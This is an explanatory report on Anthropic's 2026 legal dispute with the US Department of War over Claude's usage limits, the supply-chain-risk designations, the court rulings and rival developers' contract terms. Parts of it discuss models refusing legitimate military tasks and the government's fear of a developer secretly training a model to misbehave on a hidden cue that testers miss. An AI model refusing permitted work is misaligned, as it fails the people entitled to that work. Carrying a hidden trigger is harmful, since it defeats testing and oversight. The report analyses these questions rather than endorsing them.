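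On 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

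Anthropic and the judge both thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the first would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The Department could have resolved the contradiction by saying that it considered Claude essential without the restrictions and dangerous with them. But that answer fits badly with the legal meaning of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage and subversion. According to Heck, Hegseth also said nothing at the meeting about Claude being insecure.

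Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He concluded that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. Throughout the talks he had offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

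At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on his social media platform, Truth Social, that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called the company "radical left" and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Department. Agencies that relied on Claude, including the Department, would have six months to phase it out. He warned that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

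A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the same post, he banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and required it to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

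Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access to Claude the same day. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it, and on 2 March the Treasury announced that it was ending all use. State Department staff received internal instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic". Few of these agencies were involved in the dispute over weapons or surveillance.

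Officials prepared the formal justification for the designation only after Hegseth had announced it. Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post. He wrote that the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He cited the terms that went beyond the law, the alleged approval role, the questioning of an operation, and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

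Meanwhile, Michael and Amodei were still trading drafts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he had reviewed the latest draft with the Department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Anthropic says it received two notices later that day, both dated 3 March, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different statute with immediate effect.

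The government argues from this overlap that it was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements, because if it had been, it would not have kept negotiating after them. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the overlap showed that the Department would quietly have made a deal once it had made an example of Anthropic. Whichever is right, Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party. The email also suggests that the two sides were close to agreeing on contract language, though it doesn't show which side had changed its position.

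### Removing Claude from military systems

The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, including systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. The district court dates her memorandum to 5 March, while CBS News and Anthropic date it to 6 March. Defence contractors had to stop using Claude on Department work within the same 180 days. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative and a plan for managing the risk. The Department also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

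The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the US military used Claude in the war. Several people familiar with the work described it to the BBC, and the Polish broadcaster TVN24 relays the BBC's report in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Department's main platform for sorting intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed the data, helped identify potential military targets and prepared one-page reports for senior officers.

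That is close to lethal decisions, but if people chose and approved the targets, it was not autonomous warfare as Anthropic defined it. In a June interview, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such use would not have crossed the company's limits. The two limits therefore allowed the Department to use Claude for a great deal of warfare, and Anthropic could not tell how the Department was doing so.

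Anthropic argues that the Department can't have believed in an urgent threat of sabotage while it relied on Claude in wartime. That reliance is evidence against the more dramatic claims in Michael's memorandum. It is more consistent with a modest worry about future versions, because removing a working tool during a war would also have been risky.

The Department did not finish removing Anthropic within the six months Hegseth had ordered, which ended at the end of August. On 10 September, its technology chief said that it had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The Department expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) and was already introducing other frontier models tuned for military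 use. It had signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute.

On 5 October the Department confirmed that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The BBC's sources said staff had still been using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence work. The Department has not explained why it missed the August deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that models like Claude are hard to remove once an organisation has built them into its systems. An agency that wants the option of rejecting a supplier's terms therefore has to prepare a replacement long before a dispute begins.

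### Mythos

While the Department was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the district court, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

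The National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, belongs to the Department of Defense, so if the reports are accurate, part of the Department was adopting one Anthropic model while its leadership ordered the others removed. One of the BBC's sources also said that Department staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

Michael defended the distinction in May, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch software vulnerabilities, and said the government as a whole was handling it. This makes sense if the Department objected to limits on what it could do with Claude, since the government could use a model to repair software without first settling the rules on autonomous weapons. It makes much less sense if the Department really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own products, because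 a model with access to unpatched vulnerabilities would be especially dangerous to accept from a saboteur.

Anthropic's relations with the White House seemed to improve in the autumn, and Trump met Amodei there twice in the week before the Department announced that it had stopped using Claude. But in his November interview, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Department was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for "those things that they refuse to do". This denial was narrower than the Department's October statement, and it leaves open whether some offices still use Anthropic's models for other work.

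## What have the courts decided?

A federal district court in San Francisco has struck down one of the two supply-chain designations, along with President Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington has upheld the other designation, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

### Why there are two cases

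Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026, five days after it received the two notices. It needed two cases because the Department had relied on two supply-chain laws, according to Lawfare. One, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier has 60 days to challenge a decision under that Act directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in an ordinary trial court in California, where it could also challenge the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

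Section 3252 dates from 2010 and protects the Department's national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage such a system, secretly build harmful functions into it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

Every executive agency can use section 4713, which covers a wider range of information technology than section 3252. Section 4713's definition refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and adds extracting data to the list of things that person might do. The list ends with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of section 3252's "or otherwise subvert".

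These differences in wording matter a great deal for a company like Anthropic. An American supplier is plainly a person but is much harder to call an adversary. A company can arguably manipulate how a product works without hiding anything, whereas subverting a system suggests bad faith.

The two laws also require different procedures. Under section 3252, the defence secretary must first consult procurement officials, then find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require the Department to warn the supplier.

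Under section 4713, the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency must normally notify a supplier and give it 30 days to respond before the agency head decides whether to exclude it. Before the agency sends that notice, its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion. If there is an urgent national security interest, the agency head can exclude the supplier first and complete these steps afterwards. The Department used this exception against Anthropic.

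Neither law supports everything Hegseth announced. Just Security describes section 3252 as a tailored power for protecting the military's most sensitive systems, and argues that his statements went far beyond it. Section 3252 does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work, or order defence contractors to stop using the company in business unrelated to those systems.

### What could Anthropic do to a model after delivery?

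Both courts had to consider whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude on the Department's systems. In a declaration of 17 March, Emil Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises Anthropic's main evidence, a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. He said that once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot read the Department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and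 the program cannot block anything.

Before a new version goes into use, the cloud providers and the Department test it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with those of people and a baseline model. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

On this evidence, Anthropic can influence the model only before delivery, through training. The government's lawyers eventually made this their main concern, telling the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behaviour. A developer can do this by training a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular cue, and testers who never use that cue will probably miss the problem.

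But the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed the audit had found any. The fear also doesn't fit well with the Department's demand for "all lawful uses", because a company could sign a contract allowing those uses and still secretly tamper with its next model.

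A more realistic concern is that the model will refuse a legitimate task because Anthropic trained it to. That influence is also in place before delivery, but Anthropic openly tells customers that its models refuse some requests. Whether the law treats it as a supply-chain risk could depend on whether the court asks about subversion by an adversary or manipulation by any person.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

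Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The injunction did not require the Department to use Claude, and it left the Department free to move lawfully to other suppliers.

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Summary judgment lets a court decide claims without a trial when the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute.

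Her first ground was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove this under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the second point. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

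The government argued that the case involved no protected speech because the two sides were only negotiating a contract. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been publicly debating how the government should use AI, and contract negotiations can raise matters of public concern. She relied heavily on the government's own words to assess its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the company's hostility in the press was a reason to consider it a greater risk.

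The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Department had recorded a supply-chain concern until the disagreement became public.

Her reasoning is most persuasive for the two social media posts, which directly attack the company's views. The motive for the formal designation is harder to establish, because Anthropic refused the terms and publicly criticised them in the same few weeks. The Department had already decided in January to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, so Anthropic would probably have lost its agreement for refusing, even if it had said nothing in public. But the Department could have ended the agreement without calling Anthropic a national security risk.

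Courts apply a more lenient test to the government's responses to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin decided that this test did not apply, because the measures covered every federal agency and even contractors' private business. She added that the government would have failed it anyway. When the court asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

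Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work, so it owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier exchange could have corrected the Department's mistaken belief that the company had remote access. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping notice and a chance to respond, since the Department controls when it installs new models.

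For this part of her ruling, she relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August. In that case, the Department had publicly labelled the sensor maker Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the court held that the Department should have given Hesai notice and an opportunity to respond.

Anthropic also won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or unreasonable agency decisions. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Department's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Lin reasoned that if the Department could treat any supplier it distrusted as an adversary, the definition would hardly limit its power.

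The Department had also skipped parts of the procedure. Hegseth said that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The obvious alternative was for the Department simply to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had offered to help with. Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, did the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and he completed it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

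Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity was easier to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Its lawyers argued that the court should therefore not read the post literally. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and that the Department could enforce it quietly by not hiring companies that ignored it.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, granted a permanent injunction and refused a seven-day delay. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. The Department can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

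### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Department

The D.C. Circuit favoured the government from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend Anthropic's section 4713 designation while they considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*) against the prospect of judges managing how the Department of War obtains AI during a war.

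This decision covered only the period before a full ruling, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. In its *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also asked both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The discussion at the 19 May hearing included how hard it is to see inside an AI model and the milder ways the Department could have ended the relationship, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

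Most of the outside groups that filed briefs supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services' civilian departments, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. In June, Anthropic told the court that it had received the government's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The court later combined a second petition with the first.

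On 25 September the court denied both petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the opinion's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

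The word "manipulate" in section 4713 makes this result easier to reach there than under section 3252. A government lawyer had already used the word, worrying that Anthropic would "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the court gave weight to Anthropic's influence over new versions and to Claude's refusals of legitimate requests. Nobody has shown that those refusals were sabotage, so they are relevant mainly if "manipulate" also covers a supplier's honest decisions about how its product behaves.

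On that reading, the supplier's motive does not matter, because a commander whose model will not perform an urgent task has the same problem whether the supplier acted out of malice or on principle.

There is a good argument for reading "manipulate" more narrowly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. The broad reading could also cover every major AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and replace old models with new versions. The definition would then do little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and the outcome would depend largely on whether the secretary trusted each company.

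Anthropic made free-speech and due-process claims in this case too, and the majority rejected them, holding that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution. The ruling differs from Lin's partly because she considered the designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the designation under section 4713. That section also expressly allows an agency to act before giving notice in urgent cases. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes the ruling as upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds.

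But these differences do not fully reconcile the two rulings. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute. Lin found that the one before her was punishment for speech and was not urgent, and it is hard to see why the other would have had a different motive or been more urgent.

Judge Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits the word "not". If so, she disagreed with her colleagues about the statute, much as Lin disagreed with the Department about section 3252. Henderson had also been on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, which shows that a judge could side with the Department at that stage and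 still oppose it in the final decision.

### What is in force and what could change

The section 4713 designation stands for now, so the Department can keep Anthropic out of the purchases the designation covers, including as a subcontractor. Lin's judgment removes the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban, and protects Anthropic against Trump's directive to other agencies. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude in its unrelated commercial work without violating a valid ban. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, though neither court has required any agency to.

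This split limits Anthropic's financial losses. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures were reinstated, it expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The D.C. Circuit's ruling preserves only one of those measures. Some contractors may still avoid Anthropic to stay on good terms with the Department.

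On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government replied on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote about the petition on 20 November. He thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, since the full court rarely rehears a case, though the other judges can draw on Henderson's dissent from the panel's decision. A rehearing would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would remain in force unless the court also suspended it.

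The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final judgment in August. The D.C. Circuit has since ruled, but the rehearing petition means its ruling may not be final. Any appeal against the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin and the D.C. Circuit kept its position, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

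### What the courts have not decided

In both cases, the courts considered whether the Department acted lawfully when it excluded Anthropic. Neither case decides whether the government can compel a developer to retrain a model. The Department never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so there was no retraining order for a court to review.

The government came closest to compulsion when it demanded that Anthropic keep serving the Department during the phase-out. That demand covered only the existing model. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government could force it to continue.

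Lin's free-speech ruling would give a developer only limited help against a retraining order. She protected Anthropic's statements about its limits and the reasons for them, but did not hold that the limits themselves, or a model's refusals, are speech. A developer resisting retraining on First Amendment grounds would still have to persuade a court that they are.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't give the government power to compel retraining either. It lets the Department reject a supplier because of how the supplier might shape its models, but a developer can still leave its model unchanged and accept the loss of business.

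The courts also have not decided whether the surveillance and autonomous weapons that worried Anthropic would be legal, or exactly what "all lawful uses" would allow. Lin accepted that the Department may choose its own AI supplier, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would not have to buy Claude with the two limits.

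## What did other developers agree to, and what does "any lawful use" allow?

While Anthropic held out, the Department found other suppliers for its classified networks. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced the designation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also agreed terms by the time Google signed in late April. All three accepted some version of "any lawful use", but they seem to have kept different amounts of control over their models.

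The evidence is uneven. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract and describes other parts. The evidence on Google consists of a short company statement and press reports that mostly rely on The Information, a technology news site. The evidence on xAI is little more than press reports, such as Fortune (2026), that it accepted "any lawful purpose".

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
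|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, with written limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions | Reportedly any lawful government purpose, with wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Reportedly any lawful purpose |
| Who hosts the model | A cloud service, with no copies on devices in the field | Classified networks; no report of who operates the model | Classified networks; no report of who operates the model |
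| Who controls the safety layers | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, reportedly with a duty to adjust them | No report |
| Who may demand changes to them | Nobody outside OpenAI, by its own account | Reportedly the government | No report |
| What happens on a breach | OpenAI says it could end the contract | No report | No report |

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says its three "red lines" are no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language is narrower. It bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original privacy term ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which arguably allowed monitoring under fairly light constraints.

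On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Department accepts that this covers deliberately tracking people with personal data bought from companies. This is a real restriction because US law often allows the government to buy and use such data.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still cause disputes. Suppose an analyst gives the model a bulk file of phone locations to find one foreign agent. The model processes the movements of thousands of Americans, but the analyst could say none of them was the target.

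OpenAI also says the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would exclude the model from much of the Department's surveillance work. However, the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this assurance.

OpenAI also relies heavily on technical control. It says it runs and updates the classifiers, supplies only safety-trained models, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. If so, it can observe and block far more than Anthropic says it could once Claude was on the Department's networks. But OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over these safeguards appears in its own description of the deal, not in the quoted contract terms, so outsiders can't tell how firmly the contract protects that discretion.

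OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on the device. This is a good argument about drones that have to keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. It is weaker for weapons that stay connected, because a model in the cloud could choose a target from a video feed and send the coordinates to a launcher. Cloud hosting makes OpenAI more likely to notice such a use but doesn't prevent it.

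OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms. The quoted terms include no milder remedy, such as suspending one unit's access.

### Google's safety settings

Google is the only one of the three reported to have agreed to change its safety layers on request. According to 9to5Google, the agreement requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites The Information for this term, but had its own source for the agreement on "all lawful use".

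"Filters" probably means the classifiers around the model, and "settings" could include the thresholds at which they block something. Neither word clearly covers retraining, so Google might have to loosen a filter but still be able to refuse to retrain Gemini, its main family of models. Because it has a duty to "assist", Google would at least learn which changes the government wanted, and it could suggest narrower ones.

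In its public statement, Google supports a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The contract reportedly has similar wording. It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the wording could permit mass surveillance of Americans as long as people supervised it.

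eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Critics told of this term consider the limits largely symbolic. Google could still object that a particular use was unlawful, but an objection to a lawful use would carry little contractual weight.

Google can still choose which projects to work on, and declining to build a weapon is much easier than controlling how a customer uses a general-purpose model. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

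OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer its terms to every AI company. If the reports about Google are accurate, the Department obtained looser terms from Google two months later. The reports don't show whether Google asked for OpenAI's terms.

### The standard contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to make a similar term standard in civilian purchasing. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The developer could not have withdrawn the licence even if an agency broke the developer's usage policy. Israel's Project Nimbus contract reportedly contains a similar restriction.

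The draft would also have prohibited the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the developer's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A developer would probably have had to switch off a classifier that enforced its usage policy, but could have left trained refusals in place. This distinction would have been hard to apply, because developers often train models to refuse what their policies prohibit.

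The draft made contractors, including resellers, responsible for the developer's compliance even if the developer had not signed the contract. But an agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a developer with enough bargaining power might still have kept some limits.

GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June after industry objected. The draft removed the "any lawful purpose" provision, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The licence remained irrevocable but covered only the work defined in the contract (Venable, 2026). GSA also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

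GSA issued the current version on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets it use new contract terms before formal rulemaking. The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the current clause still gives the government a licence to use the model, but the contractor generally keeps ownership. Most of the reported changes since June favour contractors, so GSA probably did not restore the broad licence it proposed in March.

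The clause still overrides conflicting commercial agreements, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out. If the licence remains limited to the contracted work, the clause will mainly override usage policies that forbid something the agency has bought. An agency that buys a model to translate documents, for example, could not rely on the licence to start tracking people with it.

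FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must also notify the government within seven days of a change to a model that materially weakens its safety guardrails or worsens its performance. A new refusal that blocks legitimate work could count as worse performance. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. If it orders a custom version, it owns the custom work, and the contractor must normally delete any fine-tuned weights when the contract ends.

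The clause covers purchases through GSA. The Department negotiated its classified agreements with OpenAI and Google separately, and the clause does not automatically change them.

### Surveillance with bought data

A contract for "any lawful use" lets an agency use the AI system for whatever the Constitution, statutes, executive orders and its own rules allow, including a good deal of surveillance using data that companies sell.

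The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's private information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location history from a phone company. But government agencies have argued that they need no warrant to buy similar data on the open market. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they are right.

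The main statutes also leave gaps. The Stored Communications Act restricts phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover a data broker that gets location data from phone apps or advertisers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act mainly regulates interception and other compelled or covert collection, which doesn't include ordinary purchases. The Department's intelligence manual defines publicly available information to include information that the public can buy.

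U.S. government agencies already buy data about Americans. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data, including Americans' data, and did not believe it needed a warrant. The National Security Agency has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet activity. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying much of this data without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

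An intelligence agency still needs an authorised purpose, and the Department's rules forbid collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the military's role in domestic law enforcement but does not ban intelligence agencies from buying data.

Suppose a military intelligence unit with an authorised counterintelligence purpose buys a month of location records for a million phones in the United States. It asks a model to work out where each owner sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor, and to write a profile of each person. The purchase and the analysis may both be lawful. If they are, a contract for "any lawful use" would permit the work. OpenAI's revised terms would probably prohibit it, because the unit is deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data.

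The Department told OpenAI that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it. That assurance depends on what the Department means by "mass surveillance", a term with no single definition in US law. Intercepting Americans' calls without authority is illegal, but if that is all the Department means, the assurance would not cover the million profiles.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

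The Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The January 2023 version requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, how long it can operate and what kinds of targets it can attack. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

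The directive also requires realistic testing, training for operators and legal review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this senior review for an urgent military need. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including certain human-supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or base against a sudden or overwhelming attack. A ship's crew facing dozens of drones could therefore use an approved automatic defence without authorising each shot.

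The law of war still applies to all these weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But no US statute or treaty that binds the United States imposes a general ban on weapons that select their own targets.

"Any lawful use" would therefore allow a model to help control a lethal autonomous weapon if the weapon passed the required reviews and the military used it lawfully. Anthropic's limit would have prohibited this even if the Department had approved the weapon.

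The restriction in OpenAI's contract applies where policy requires "human control", but the directive requires "human judgment". The Department could argue that a commander can exercise enough judgment in advance without controlling each attack. OpenAI could reply that the two phrases mean much the same thing in this contract. The wording OpenAI published does not settle which reading is correct.

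### Today's law and future law

The Department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires only that the defence secretary notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of making a change. Congress could set stricter rules by statute, though Axios reported in April that lawmakers were far from passing guardrails for military AI.

Suppose that in 2027 the Department revises the directive so that cheap attack drones no longer need realistic testing before use. One developer's contract permits "any lawful use", while another's permits lawful use but requires the Department to follow the directive's testing rules as they stood on 25 January 2023. The Department wants to put both companies' models into untested drones.

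Under the "any lawful use" contract, the Department can do so once the revision takes effect, if no other law prevents it. The developer cannot object under the contract, even if it signed only because the old directive required testing. Under the contract with the dated rules, the Department must still test the drones, although its own policy no longer requires this.

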